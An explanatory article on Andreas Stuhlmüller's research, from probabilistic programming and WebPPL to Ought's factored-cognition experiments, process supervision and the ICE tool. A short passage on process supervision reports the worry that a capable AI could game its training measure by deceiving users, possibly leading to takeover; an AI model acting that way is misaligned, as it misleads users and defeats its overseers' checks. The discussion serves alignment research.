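# Andreas Stuhlmüller: from probabilistic programming to Ought and Elicit

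## Research on probabilistic programming at MIT and Stanford

Andreas Stuhlmüller is a cognitive scientist and programming-language researcher. He cofounded Ought, a nonprofit that worked on AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend, even when the systems are more capable than their overseers), and now runs Elicit, a company whose AI tools help researchers find and weigh evidence. He wrote his bachelor's thesis at the University of Osnabrück in 2009, on inferring small random programs from the tree-shaped objects they generate. He received his doctorate from MIT's Department of Brain and Cognitive Sciences in 2015, advised by Joshua Tenenbaum, whose MIT group he worked in, and Noah Goodman. Goodman is now a Stanford professor, but his *Curriculum Vitae* lists research posts at MIT from 2005 until he moved to Stanford in 2010. Before cofounding Ought, Stuhlmüller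 was a postdoc in Goodman's lab at Stanford, according to Elicit's *Our team* page.

### Programs that make random choices

Most of the MIT and Stanford research concerns probabilistic programs, which are computer programs that make random choices. Because the output can differ from run to run, a probabilistic program defines a probability distribution over outputs. The example below describes a car with an unreliable warning light and is written in WebPPL, a language that Stuhlmüller and Goodman built.

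```
var model = function() {
  var fault = flip(0.01)
  var light = fault ? flip(0.9) : flip(0.05)
  condition(light)
  return fault
}
Infer({model: model})
```

The call `flip(0.01)` returns true one time in a hundred, so one car in a hundred has a fault. The light comes on in 90% of faulty cars and 5% of sound ones. The next line, `condition(light)`, discards every run in which the light stayed off. This is called conditioning, which means updating a distribution on the assumption that something is true. Inference is computing the resulting distribution, which here takes a few seconds by hand. The probability of a fault and a lit light is 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.009, and the probability of no fault and a lit light is 0.99 × 0.05 = 0.0495. The chance of a fault given the light is therefore 0.009 / (0.009 + 0.0495), or about 15%. Inference thus gives the probability of a cause from its effect, even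 though the programmer wrote the model from cause to effect.

Whoever writes the model does not have to work out that arithmetic, because one general inference procedure works for every program in the language. This is most of the attraction for cognitive scientists, who can write a hypothesis about how people think as a short program and change the hypothesis by editing the code. In his doctoral thesis, *Modeling cognition with probabilistic programs* (2015), Stuhlmüller first used such programs to represent concepts that have parts and relations and can contain smaller copies of themselves. He reported initial experimental evidence that people generalise from examples of these concepts roughly as the programs predict. He then turned to reasoning about other people, which requires a feature that earlier formalisms lacked.

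### One mind inside another

The thesis's main idea is that a model written as a probabilistic program can contain conditioning, as well as being conditioned from outside. Normally a statistician writes a model, conditions it on data and reads off the result. But people also condition when they reason, so a model of a person thinking about another person has to include that conditioning.

Rejection sampling, the crudest method of inference, is the easiest way to see why a program can do this. It draws a run at random, returns the result if the condition holds, and otherwise starts again. This is an ordinary function that sometimes calls itself, and any language with random choices and recursion can express it, as Goodman points out in *The Principles and Practice of Probabilistic Programming*. It can therefore go anywhere in a program, including inside another function of the same kind. *Reasoning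 about reasoning by nested conditioning* (Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2014) uses this nesting to express examples from game theory, artificial intelligence and linguistics in one notation.

The linguistic example is the best known. Someone says "some of the apples are red", and the hearer concludes that not all of them are. Yet "some" is literally true when all of them are. Linguists call the extra inference a scalar implicature. Suppose there are three apples, every number of red ones from zero to three is equally likely beforehand, and the speaker knows the number and can say "none", "some" or "all". In WebPPL the speaker and the listener look like this:

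```
var speaker = function(red) {
  return Infer({model: function() {
    var word = uniformDraw(['none', 'some', 'all'])
    condition(sample(literalListener(word)) === red)
    return word
  }})
}
var listener = function(word) {
  return Infer({model: function() {
    var red = uniformDraw([0, 1, 2, 3])
    condition(sample(speaker(red)) === word)
    return red
  }})
}
```

The model nests three acts of conditioning. The function `literalListener`, which the code leaves out, conditions only on the word being true. The speaker considers a word, imagines what a literal listener would guess on hearing it, and keeps the word if the guess is right. The listener considers a number of red apples, imagines what the speaker would say, and keeps the number if the word matches.

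The literal listener who hears "some" rules out zero and gives one, two and three red apples a probability of 1/3 each. On hearing "all" this listener would be certain of three. A speaker looking at three red apples therefore has two true words available, with weights 1 for "all" and 1/3 for "some", and says "some" with probability (1/3) / (4/3) = 1/4. A speaker looking at one or two red apples has no true word but "some". The outer listener weighs these cases against each other:

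| Red apples | Literal listener after "some" | Speaker's chance of saying "some" | Listener who models the speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 1 | 4/9 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 1 | 4/9 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 1/4 | 1/9 |

The probability of "all three" has dropped from 1/3 to 1/9, and nobody had to put "not all" into the meaning of "some".

Goodman and Stuhlmüller (2013), in *Knowledge and Implicature*, added two things to this scheme: a speaker who may not know everything, and a dial for how hard the speaker tries. If the speaker has access *a* to the apples and makes observation *o*, the probability of word *w* is

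$$P_{speaker}(w \mid o, a) \propto \exp\big(\alpha \, E_{P(s \mid o,a)}[\ln P_{lex}(s \mid w)]\big)$$

Here *s* is the true number of red apples and $P_{lex}$ is the literal listener's belief. The expectation is over the values of *s* that the speaker still thinks possible. When α = 1 and the speaker has full knowledge, the formula reduces to the apple example. A speaker with a larger α picks the most informative word more reliably. At α = 3.4, which best fitted their data, the 1/9 in the table would shrink to about 1%.

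The implicature can disappear when the listener knows that the speaker has seen only some of the apples. Suppose she has looked at two of the three and both were red. "All" might be false, and the logarithm of zero makes the penalty for a possibly false word infinite. She therefore says "some" whether or not the third apple is red, so the listener can't tell from the word which is the case.

### What the two experiments found

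That prediction could easily have failed. If a specialised language module infers "not all" from "some", the number of apples the speaker has inspected should not affect the inference.

To test this, Goodman and Stuhlmüller recruited fifty people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and put them in the listener's position. In one story, Laura's company receives letters that almost always have checks inside, and three letters arrive today. Participants divided $100 among zero, one, two and three checks according to what they expected. In the story, Laura then calls to say that she has looked at one, two or all three of the letters and that some of the letters have checks inside. Participants bet again, and also bet on whether Laura knew the exact number. The letters had to contain checks "almost always" because, if people doubted from the start that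 all three did, a low bet on three would reveal nothing about how they understood the word "some".

When Laura had looked at all three letters, participants bet far less on three than on two. When she had looked at only one or two, bets on two did not exceed bets on three. However, participants did not always accept that Laura was ignorant. After she had looked at two letters, they put about $35 on average on her knowing the exact number. The main analysis therefore excluded every answer in which the participant's bet about her knowledge was under $70 in the expected direction, leaving only about thirty of the fifty answers in each partial-knowledge condition. With so few answers, failing to find a difference is weak evidence that none exists. The comparison across conditions is stronger evidence, because people bet significantly less on three when Laura had seen all the letters than when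 she had seen one or two.

The second experiment, with another fifty participants, replaced "some" with a number and was the harder test. Goodman and Stuhlmüller assumed that "one" literally means "at least one". If Laura has seen all three letters and says that one has a check, the listener should conclude that exactly one does. If she has seen only one letter, the other two could also have checks. If she has seen two, she has presumably found one with a check and one without, so the total could be one or two but not three. Bets followed this pattern. Participants put significantly more on one than on three, but no more on one than on two. A mechanism that merely switches off the implicature when the speaker lacks full knowledge would not produce this intermediate result.

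With two adjustable parameters, the model's predictions correlated with the average bets across both experiments at 0.96. When the excluded answers were restored and the model used each participant's own expectations, the correlation was 0.95. The median for individual participants was 0.75, which is a better measure of how well the model describes any one person. They did not fit a rival model to the same bets. They conceded that the grammatical account could be amended so that a speaker's ignorance blocks the implicature, but argued that it would need further changes to explain the number words. Related work in game theory assumes perfectly optimising speakers and long chains of "I think that you think", but a simpler theory with one such step and an imperfect speaker was enough to fit the bets.

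Other researchers took up the approach. The linguist Degen reviewed a decade of its rapid development in *The Rational Speech Act Framework* (2023). In *RSA models of scalar implicature*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz treats the inference from "some" to "not all" as the textbook case and credits the 2013 explanation.

### The cost of nesting, and three ways to reduce it

A nested model takes little code to write but a lot of computation to run. In the apple program, the outer listener tries four numbers, the speaker tries three words for each number, and the literal listener tries four numbers again for each word, which makes 48 combinations. Each additional speaker-listener pair multiplies the total by twelve. Most of this work is repetition, because the literal listener can hear only three different words. The program could compute the three answers once, store them and reuse them throughout.

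Storing and reusing answers to subproblems is called dynamic programming, and Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2012), in *A Dynamic Programming Algorithm for Inference in Recursive Probabilistic Programs*, made it work automatically for any program whose random choices are discrete. The obstacle is recursion. A rejection sampler calls itself with the same inputs, so a procedure that tries to look up its distribution finds that it must first know its distribution. Their algorithm writes the circularity down as an equation. For the car, let *x* be the probability that the sampler eventually returns "fault". Either the first run has a fault and a lit lamp (0.009), or the lamp is off (0.9415) and everything starts over:

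$$x = 0.009 + 0.9415\,x$$

Solving for *x* gives 0.009 / 0.0585, the same 15% as before. A larger program gives many equations. The algorithm groups the ones that depend on each other and solves the groups in order, repeating the calculation within a group until the values settle.

On a language model of the "some" type, computing time grew in proportion to the depth of the reasoning, while it grew exponentially for the sampling methods they compared. They also tried a randomised version of the blue-eyed islanders, a logic puzzle in which each islander must deduce his own eye colour from the fact that the others do not leave day after day. With four islanders, all blue-eyed, the program gave a high probability that everyone would leave on the fourth day. The sampling methods could not handle even four islanders.

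Exactness matters for correctness as well as speed. Rainforth (2018), in *Nesting Probabilistic Programs*, agreed that nested programs can express models of agents who reason about other agents, but showed that existing systems estimated such models in statistically inconsistent ways, meaning that the estimates need not converge to the right answer as computation increases. He also set out conditions under which nested estimates do converge. Because the problem comes from sampling, programs have to meet these conditions unless they are small enough to solve exactly.

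The second algorithm was motivated by the speed of human perception. People recognise a face or a word in a few hundred milliseconds, while sampling methods typically need many iterations to give a reasonable answer. *Learning Stochastic Inverses* (Stuhlmüller, Taylor and Goodman, 2013) suggested that people face many similar problems and can reuse work from one to the next, a setting the paper called amortized inference. For example, the brightness of a patch of wall depends on the light falling on it and on how much the paint reflects, and a model runs from those two causes to the brightness. A stochastic inverse is a learned rule for the opposite direction. One rule infers the likely light from the brightness, and another infers the paint's likely reflectance from the brightness and the light. Applying such rules in sequence runs the model backwards.

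Because each rule is local, rules learned from samples of past inferences about one set of observations hold for any other set, as the three proved. A half-trained rule will be wrong, so they used the rules only to propose answers within Metropolis–Hastings, a standard sampling scheme that corrects the error by accepting or rejecting each proposal. In a network of 120 yes-or-no variables, proposals that changed up to twenty variables at once did worse than the usual one-at-a-time method after little training, but better after more. Across 216 networks from a public competition, the learned proposals frequently helped. Networks with nearly deterministic links remained hard because the method learns from good samples, which are scarce in those networks.

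Stuhlmüller, Hawkins and colleagues (2015), in *Coarse-to-Fine Sequential Monte Carlo for Probabilistic Programs*, took the third route, getting a rough picture first and filling in detail where it looks promising. If a hidden number lies between 1 and 256, the program first treats 5 to 8 as one value, then 5 to 6, then 5 alone. At each level it scores the candidates, and the inference method concentrates on those that score well. The rough scores guide the search but could distort the final answer, so the transformed program subtracts each of them at the next level down, leaving only the finest scores in the result.

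They tested this on a problem with three hidden variables of 256 values each, which gives almost 17 million combinations at every time step. The coarse-to-fine version gave better estimates than the plain one in the same time, but made no difference when there were few combinations. They acknowledged that the comparison methods were weak, that they did not expect the results to impress in absolute terms, and that the user still has to say which values belong together. Of the three algorithms, this one has the weakest evidence. The thesis also presents all three as possible building blocks for an account of how human minds carry out inference.

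### WebPPL

WebPPL, pronounced "web people", brought this kind of modelling to the web browser. Goodman and Stuhlmüller (2014) build the language step by step in *The Design and Implementation of Probabilistic Programming Languages*, an online book that grew out of a class they taught at the ESSLLI summer school that year. WebPPL is a subset of JavaScript, without loops or variable reassignment, to which random choices and inference have been added. The restrictions make it easy to rewrite a program so that at every random choice the rest of the computation is available as a function. An inference method can then pause at `flip(0.01)`, run the rest of the program with "true", and return to run it with "false". Without changing the model, the user can choose to list all the runs, filter a population of trial runs in stages, or take a random walk through the possible runs.

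The book's examples cover the pragmatics of "some", working out a sentence's meaning from its grammar, and finding the hidden structure behind an image. The coarse-to-fine programs were also written in WebPPL. The language came to be used for teaching as well, and newcomers build their first models in it in the *Tutorial* on probabilistic programming from MIT's Center for Brains, Minds and Machines. Stuhlmüller and the researcher Owain Evans used WebPPL to infer people's preferences from their choices, which are often mistaken. The latest release listed on GitPedia's *Webppl* page dates from April 2019.

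## The move to AI alignment and the founding of Ought

Stuhlmüller's work with Evans on mistaken choices connects his cognitive science to AI alignment. An AI system must learn what people want before it can pursue it, and people's choices are an obvious source of evidence. But people often choose badly. For example, the choices of someone who smokes every day but wishes to quit suggest that they value smoking.

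The standard methods of inferring preferences from behaviour, called inverse reinforcement learning, assume that a person picks the best option apart from random slips. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) instead models systematic errors, which arise because people can hold false beliefs or make plans they later abandon. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, funded the work as part of a project that also asked whether an AI could learn all of human values this way.

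### Preferences behind inconsistent choices

Psychologists often explain abandoned plans with hyperbolic discounting. In the simplest version, a reward feels worth its full value divided by one plus the delay. Suppose Alice sets out for a vegetarian cafe that is five steps away and worth 16 to her. At step three, she will pass a donut shop worth 10.

| Where Alice is | Cafe | Donut shop |
|---|---|---|
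| Step 0 | 16/6 = 2.67 | 10/4 = 2.50 |
| Step 1 | 16/5 = 3.20 | 10/3 = 3.33 |
| Step 3 | 16/3 = 5.33 | 10/1 = 10 |

She starts out preferring the cafe, but after one step she prefers the donut shop, and at its door she prefers it by a wide margin. An observer who assumes that she is consistent wrongly concludes that she values donuts more. A discount of a fixed percentage per step would never cause this reversal, because both values would grow by the same factor as she walked.

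Evans and colleagues used a similar story, but their map has a second branch of the donut shop, closer to where Alice starts. Someone who simply wanted a donut would have gone there, so her route is inefficient whichever place she prefers, and the standard model can account for it only as noise.

Alice is what the paper calls a Naive planner, who doesn't foresee her own change of mind. Beth, a Sophisticated planner with similar tastes, does foresee it and takes a longer route that avoids the donut shop. The expected utility of an action *a* in situation *s*, seen from a delay *d*, is

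$$EU_{s,d}[a] = \frac{1}{1+kd}\,U(s,a) + \mathbb{E}\big[EU_{s',d+1}[a']\big]$$

where *U* is the undiscounted reward, *k* sets how steeply the person discounts, and the primes mark the next step. The two planners differ only in how they imagine choosing *a′*. Alice imagines choosing it with a delay of *d* + 1, as if her later self would weigh everything as she does now. Beth imagines choosing it with a delay of zero, which is how she really will choose when she gets there. In WebPPL this is a change to one argument of a function, and the planner's model of her later self is another case of one mind inside another.

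The program infers preferences by computing how probable the observed steps are under many combinations of rewards, beliefs, discount rates, noise levels and planner types. From Alice's walk, it infers that she is either very erratic or Naive. If she is Naive, she must value the cafe more than the donut, since she headed for it, but not by enough to resist the donut. If Beth's detour leads past a closed noodle shop, there is another possible explanation, which is that she may have wanted noodles and not known the shop was closed.

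Evans and colleagues then checked whether people reason in the same way. In the first experiment, 120 participants saw two walks that suggested the walker liked the cafe, then saw either Alice's or Beth's walk and rated four explanations for it. They rated giving in to temptation highest for Alice and avoiding it highest for Beth. In the second, 31 people explained Alice's walk in their own words and 40 explained Beth's, this time without being told what the walker knew or liked. The three most likely kinds of explanation were the same for the model and the participants, though false beliefs and plain preferences ranked above temptation in both.

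The third experiment is the most relevant to alignment. Fifty people saw someone choose the donut shop twice and the cafe once, with the cafe visit following Beth's detour. Counting visits would favour donuts. The model gave a 59% probability that the person preferred the cafe, and 54% of participants agreed. Evans and colleagues call this a majority, but their stated margin of seven points reaches below half. That margin is supposed to be a 95% interval, but for fifty yes-or-no answers it looks more like one standard error. The result does show that many people don't simply count visits, but it can't show that they were right about the person's preference. Evans and colleagues named a better standard than human intuition as a priority for later work.

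The problem is still open. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) studied people who are still learning how to get what they want. They proved that an observer can recover the preferences under some models of such a learner, but that no such guarantee is possible under others.

Evans and Stuhlmüller worked with John Salvatier and Daniel Filan to turn the approach into an online textbook, *Modeling Agents with Probabilistic Programs*, whose simulated planners run in the reader's browser. They also worked on the safety of AI systems that learn by trial and error. In Stuhlmüller's summary of *Trial without Error* (2018), a program learned from a human overseer when to step in, and it then blocked all the simple catastrophes in Atari games but not the more complex ones.

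### From the university to a nonprofit

Stuhlmüller had wanted to influence AI since his teens. In the Latent Space podcast episode *Supervise the Process of AI Research*, he recalled spending a year after high school on a startup that was supposed to make him rich enough to do so. When it didn't, he went to university. The usual next step after his Stanford postdoc was an academic career, but he thought academia was a poor place to build tools because professors can't easily hire great engineers and work is organized around one paper after another. He tried a startup again but decided it was too early, because the technology for getting machines to reason did not yet exist. A nonprofit research lab could work on the problem in the meantime.

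Stuhlmüller's 2016 notes, *Dialog Markets*, describe a tool for questions whose answers depend on who is asking. A search engine can answer "What is the capital of Turkey?" but not "What career is right for me?" In the proposed market, the asker pledges a reward, and people and machines earn shares of it by contributing follow-up questions and other useful replies. The hard part is dividing the reward. Stuhlmüller suggested using the market for this too, by asking it how much the asker should pay for each contribution. He recognized that this was circular, since good answers to that question depend on good incentives, which the answers are meant to provide. Ought inherited from these notes the ideas that many contributors, human or machine, each add a small piece to an answer, and that the same system can take on questions about how to run itself.

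Sources date Ought's founding to either 2017 or 2018, but the evidence is stronger for 2017. Evans gave a workshop talk that year on what became a joint project with Ought (*Machine Learning for Human Deliberative Judgment*, 2017). Ought's *Predicting Slow Judgments* dates the project's slides to a 2017 workshop. Evans's *Predicting Slow Judgment*, evidently the same slides, lists Stuhlmüller with Ought's web address. The later date probably comes from Ought's first large grant. In May 2018, Open Philanthropy awarded the "new organization" $525,000 to hire up to four people (*Ought — General Support (2018)*, 2018).

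Open Philanthropy followed with $1,000,000 over two years in 2019. Its *Ought — General Support (2020)* (2020) records another $1,593,333 in January 2020. Leo (2022), an editor of the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki, listed the other donors up to July 2022: $5 million from the Future Fund, nearly $800,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and $60,000 from Effective Altruism Funds.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, gave Ought a grant of his own and sat on its board with Stuhlmüller and Evans. He also advised Open Philanthropy, which cited his enthusiasm as one reason for its 2018 award and said that it trusted his judgement. Ought's main research question came from his work, so the award was not an independent check on whether that question was a good one. According to Ought's team page, Evans later joined the staff as a researcher. The page also lists Jungwon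 Byun, who arrived in 2019, as a cofounder.

### Factored cognition

Ought's central idea was factored cognition, which means splitting a complex thinking task into small tasks and giving each to a worker who sees only a little context. A worker has perhaps fifteen minutes with a question and can make notes, write an answer, or ask sub-questions. Each sub-question goes to a different worker, who sees only that question and can split it again. The answers go back to whoever asked, and the questions form a tree with the original at the top. Each worker divides a budget among the sub-questions, which keeps the tree from growing without limit. Because a book won't fit in a question, workers can pass a pointer to it, and someone further down the tree can open just the relevant page.

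Ought later gave an example in a question-and-answer session on the Effective Altruism Forum. Suppose the question is whether a medical study was double-blind, meaning that neither patients nor researchers knew who got the real treatment. One worker splits this into a question about the patients and one about the researchers. The worker who gets the question about the patients asks, among other things, whether there was a placebo. This question becomes a search for paragraphs about placebos. Finally, a worker reads a single paragraph and says whether it mentions a placebo.

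In principle such a tree can carry out any computation, since workers who follow simple rules can imitate a programming language. If the method fails, it will be because people who each see so little can't find the right steps. Stuhlmüller's example of a hard case was an exercise from halfway through a mathematics textbook. A student who gets that far has built up concepts and instincts over weeks, and Stuhlmüller wasn't sure how strangers with fifteen minutes each could make up for not having them.

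The connection to AI is Christiano's proposal for training systems that become more capable than their overseers. A person answers questions with the help of several assistants, who handle the sub-questions. This step is called amplification because the team can answer harder questions than the person could alone. Developers then train an AI system to give the team's answers directly and quickly, a step called distillation. Copies of that system replace the assistants, so the person can answer even harder questions, and the cycle repeats. If everyone asks two sub-questions, each round roughly doubles the size of the imaginary team whose work the system imitates.

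The approach is attractive for alignment because every step in the tree is one that a person would endorse, which is a form of process supervision. Its success depends largely on whether people can do difficult thinking in such small pieces. Ought could test this before capable language models existed by using people in place of the models.

### Three experiments

The first experiment was about distillation, which requires a fast system to predict what somebody would conclude after long thought. In *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018) tried to reduce the cost of training data by collecting a few careful judgments, which are expensive, and many quick ones, which might carry some of the same information.

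Volunteers gave probabilities for two kinds of statement. Some required mental estimation, such as whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kilograms, and others were claims by American politicians, which participants could research online. For estimates, participants answered within 15 seconds, could revise during the next minute, and could revise again during the three minutes after that. For political claims, the three periods were 30, 90 and 360 seconds. More than 800 people gave about 25,000 judgments.

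As the report's abstract acknowledges, the data were a poor test. Extra time improved accuracy less than expected, which left a smaller gap for an algorithm to bridge. Differences between participants were hard to tell from noise, which defeated the plan to predict one person's judgment from those of similar people. The data were also sparse, with an average of only about three people per estimation question and about two per political claim, by the report's figures. Evans and colleagues therefore learned more about how to collect such data than about whether fast judgments predict slow ones.

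Ought's second experiment was a relay in which programmers took turns on a puzzle from Project Euler, a website of mathematical problems that people solve by writing code. Each programmer worked for about ten minutes, then handed written notes to the next. Participants recalled spending much of their turn catching up and repeating work that others had already done. Sometimes one person ignored the notes and solved the whole puzzle in a single turn. But one participant remembered a problem that divided well because it needed a fast test for prime numbers, which somebody could write in ten minutes without understanding the rest. These accounts are recollections, and a relay is an awkward test of factored cognition because each player inherits the entire problem.

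The third experiment came closer to testing the real idea. In *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, Ought (2020) tested whether people who each see one step of an argument can together tell a good argument from a bad one. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a true or false claim about it, and had to be at least 90% sure which it was. Whether the claim was true or false, the expert then defended it with a few subclaims, each backed by short quotations. A second expert added quotations that undermined the argument. The experts played the part of an AI system that has read more than its overseers.

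Judges never saw the review. One judge might see a subclaim and its quotations, while another might see the main claim and its subclaims. Each gave a probability. At least four people judged every step, and an argument passed only if all its steps did. The analysis covered 49 reviews (24 true claims and 25 false ones) and 2,722 judgments.

Participants shown only the claim guessed correctly for 20 of the original 51, no better than chance. With the full two-level arguments, the best setting accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and only 1 of the 25 false ones, for an overall accuracy of 69%. Nearly all the errors were rejections of true claims, and Ought cared most about not accepting false ones.

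But judges disagreed widely about the same step, so the result depended on whose judgment counted. The 69% came from taking nearly the lowest judgment on each step and requiring it to exceed 23%, a favorable rule that Ought chose after seeing the data. Using the 25th-percentile judgment and requiring 50% let through 9 false claims and rejected 12 true ones. Ought also acknowledged that its own employees had written both the claims and the arguments, and that some judges saw more than one step of the same argument. The experiment also could not show that two levels worked better than one, which had reached 65% under its own best setting. This matters because the approach assumes that deeper trees can handle harder questions.

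### Whether hard problems come apart

The mistakes in the third experiment illustrate the main objection to factored cognition. One false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. In the quotations, Ebert called them "rich kids" and "brats", which could describe high-school students, but he meant immature adults. Anyone who read the whole review would know this, because one of them, for example, had graduated from college. But the evidence was scattered across the review, and the second expert could reply only with quotations of up to 200 characters. True claims were also hard to support, because a reviewer can spend two paragraphs showing that a film is avant-garde without saying so in any one sentence.

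Critics argue that most hard problems are like this. Ten engineers can design a better device than any one of them could, but they do it by constantly explaining things to each other until each understands much of what the others are doing. The best fix for a fault in the device's laser may be to change the software, or to discover that the customer never needed such precision. Someone who sees only the question about the laser will find neither. By the same reasoning, a hundred engineers with a tenth of the time each would produce nothing. The objection is especially damaging to Christiano's scheme, which splits the pieces repeatedly, so one piece that can't be split can spoil the final answer.

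Another worry is that a worker near the bottom of the tree might return a wrong but compelling message, which the next worker finds convincing enough to pass on. A very large tree will contain many such messages, and the ones that reach the top will be those people find hardest to resist, even if every worker is honest.

Defenders reply that a company is a bad guide to a team of AI systems. Employees have careers and rivalries, whereas copies of one system could all work towards the same end. A company also has to train each new employee in its way of working, while developers could teach an elaborate method to one system and copy it. Defenders add that groups such as companies routinely do what no individual can, despite the difficulty of coordinating. The critics answer that even small firms full of well-meaning people struggle to share what they know, and that organisations don't usually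 get wiser as they grow.

The reply about easy copying is the best of these because it removes a real drawback. But copying doesn't help a worker who lacks the relevant fact, and office politics can't explain the errors of Ought's judges. Still, the activists example supports the critics less than it first appears to. A second expert who could write "one of them is a college graduate" would have exposed the false claim, and Ought proposed allowing this in later trials. The problem may have been the rule allowing only quotations, and deeper trees might have saved some of the true claims.

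Ought described the same difficulty in 2022, when a member of the forum raised a harsh critique of factored cognition. Its staff found the critique interesting and named researchers at New York University, OpenAI and DeepMind who wanted to pursue the approach. But they also said choosing a task for the early experiments had been about as hard as choosing the method. When a trial failed, they could not easily tell whether splitting up problems was a bad idea or they had picked the wrong problem to split.

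## The case for supervising how AI systems reason

By 2022, language models could do some of the small tasks that Ought had been giving to people, though Ought considered them barely good enough to replace crowd workers. Ought began writing language model programs, in which ordinary code calls a language model many times, each time for one defined step of a larger task. Developers more often trained a single model until its answers scored well.

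In Ought's *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022), Stuhlmüller and Byun explained why the organization worked differently. Process supervision means training or checking an AI system on the steps of its reasoning, while outcome supervision uses only its final result. For example, developers using outcome supervision would train a business advice system on later profits, so it would learn to give whatever advice had led to profits. Under process supervision, they would train it to recommend what a well-informed person finds sensible before the results are known. They could also combine the two, with people picking out the sensible options and a profit-predicting model choosing among them.

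### The 2022 argument

The argument begins with tasks whose outcomes can't be scored quickly. A company soon learns whether a video keeps people watching, but nobody can wait thirty years to grade a forecast of a vaccine's long-term effects. Policy decisions and theoretical research have the same problem. If AI learns only from outcomes, it will improve faster at holding people's attention than at helping them think ahead. Process supervision avoids the wait if someone can break the long task into short steps that people can judge. Ought's experiments with people had not settled whether this is possible.

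Stuhlmüller and Byun also worried about systems that game their measure of success. Developers can't write down everything they care about, so they train on a stand-in, such as whether users rate the result highly. It may be easier for a capable system to raise the rating by deceiving users than by doing the job, and Stuhlmüller and Byun thought this could end in AI systems taking over. If people understand what each component does and have good reasons to think it works well, they don't need to train the whole system on one overall score. But people's judgments of the steps are also a measure, and only evidence can show whether they are harder to game.

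The next claim is that both approaches tend to lock in, outcome supervision more so. Suppose a developer builds a system from meaningful parts, then adjusts them all together to raise one score. The score nearly always rises, but the parts gradually stop doing the jobs they were built for, and undoing those changes would mean accepting a lower score. For example, MuZero, a DeepMind program that plays Go and chess, has a component that looks like a model of the game. Because training shaped all the components together, that component need not represent the game in a way a person could interpret.

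One part of a process-based system might protect it by reviewing proposed changes and rejecting any that blurred the parts' roles. Stuhlmüller and Byun admitted that this was the weaker kind of lock-in, because it works for one system at a time and needs a fairly sharp line between clear and unclear roles. A company under pressure to raise the score also seems to have little reason to install such a reviewer. Cost may be a better reason to keep parts separate, since many products can share one general-purpose vision component.

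They thought neither approach had won yet. Most software in 2022 contained little machine learning, and they took this to mean that process was ahead, but in vision and language, end-to-end training had already beaten more structured systems. The claims about lock-in and about which approach will win are predictions about what developers will do, so evidence can count against them, while the conclusion that people should work on process now is a recommendation. If early advanced systems cause trouble, people will want an alternative, and they can switch only to one that already works well.

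Ivan Vendrov, commenting on the post, doubted that complex process-based systems are easier to understand. Someone who knows what a system was trained to achieve, and in what setting, may predict its failures better than someone facing thousands of lines of human-written code. If so, people might do better to spend their limited time specifying the outcome. Ought conceded later in 2022 that it could not avoid end-to-end training entirely, and that it sometimes worried about splitting up problems too eagerly. It still expected less end-to-end training to help, because small models with narrow tasks have less room for hidden knowledge.

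### One clinical trial, step by step

Reviewers of medical research often need to know whether a trial used a placebo, a dummy treatment that participants can't tell from the real one. Stuhlmüller built a program to find out. *Iterated Decomposition* (Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues, 2023) describes this case and two others. In the paper's worked example, researchers gave communities in Malawi, Niger and Tanzania either the antibiotic azithromycin or a placebo.

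One of the program's two approaches to the question starts from the trial's arms, the groups that received different treatments. To find the relevant text, the program has the model compare paragraphs two at a time and pick the one that better identifies the arms. The model picks paragraph 12, which describes who received what, over paragraph 7, which gives background on the disease. From the best paragraphs, it lists two arms, azithromycin and placebo. In further calls, the model describes each arm and answers yes to whether either looks like a placebo. It also answers yes to whether participants could tell which arm they were in, apparently by mistake, since the two liquids came in identical bottles. A rule in the code turns this combination of answers into "unclear".

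The other approach is cruder. The program asks about every paragraph separately and combines the answers, as in this simplified Python:

```
def used_placebo(paragraphs):
    question = "Did the paper use a placebo?"
    answers = [ask_model(p, question) for p in paragraphs]
    if "No" in answers:
        return "No"
    return "Yes" if "Yes" in answers else "No"
```

One paragraph describes the placebo as the azithromycin liquid without the drug. The model outputs "yes" for that paragraph and never outputs "no", so the function returns "Yes". A final rule compares this with the other result, "unclear". Since the two don't contradict each other, the program concludes that the trial used a placebo, then ranks the paragraphs again to identify it.

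The final answer is right, but one step was wrong, and nobody could see that from the answer alone. Ought built the Interactive Composition Explorer, or ICE, to find such mistakes. ICE records every call a program makes and displays this trace in a web browser. One pane shows the calls as a tree, in which each question expands to show its subquestions. Another lists all the calls to one function, so that a developer can compare the answers for every paragraph. Selecting a call shows the text the model received, its reply and the code responsible. The placebo traces showed that the first approach was almost useless, because whenever it found a likely placebo, it also answered that participants might have been able to recognize it.

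Splitting a task into separate calls can also ensure that the result depends on the answers from earlier calls, provided the last call receives only those answers and nothing else it could use to solve the task. When a model writes out its reasoning and conclusion in one call, it might have reached the same conclusion without the reasoning.

In October 2022, Ought released ICE along with a tutorial for other researchers. Ought's *Interactive Composition Explorer* says that the same program can run with models, people or a mixture of the two. Researchers could therefore still use people to test a way of splitting up a problem.

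### Did the programs give better answers?

Iterated decomposition is a way of writing these programs by repeatedly finding and revising the steps that fail. Reppert and colleagues started with a simple version and ran it on papers for which they knew the right answers. They used ICE to find the step that had failed, revised it by splitting it further, giving it more context or rewording the request, and then ran the program again. Their baseline was the method that Elicit used at the time, in which a ranking model chose one paragraph and a language model answered from it. On the placebo question, the baseline misjudged 14 trials, all of which had a placebo. Each time, the ranking model had missed the passage that showed this most clearly.

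| Task | Answers tested | Baseline accuracy | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the trial use a placebo? | 48 | 71% | 98% |
| What was the placebo? | 20 | 25% | 65% |
| How well did participants adhere to the treatment? | 135 | 53% | 70% |
| Qasper, a set of questions about language-processing papers | 100 | 38% | 69% |

The final program described placebos correctly in 13 of 20 cases, compared with 5 for the baseline, which is a large gain but from a small sample. Detecting placebos needed no AI. A simple search for words such as "placebo" and "open-label" was right 94% of the time, though it could describe only 10% of the placebos.

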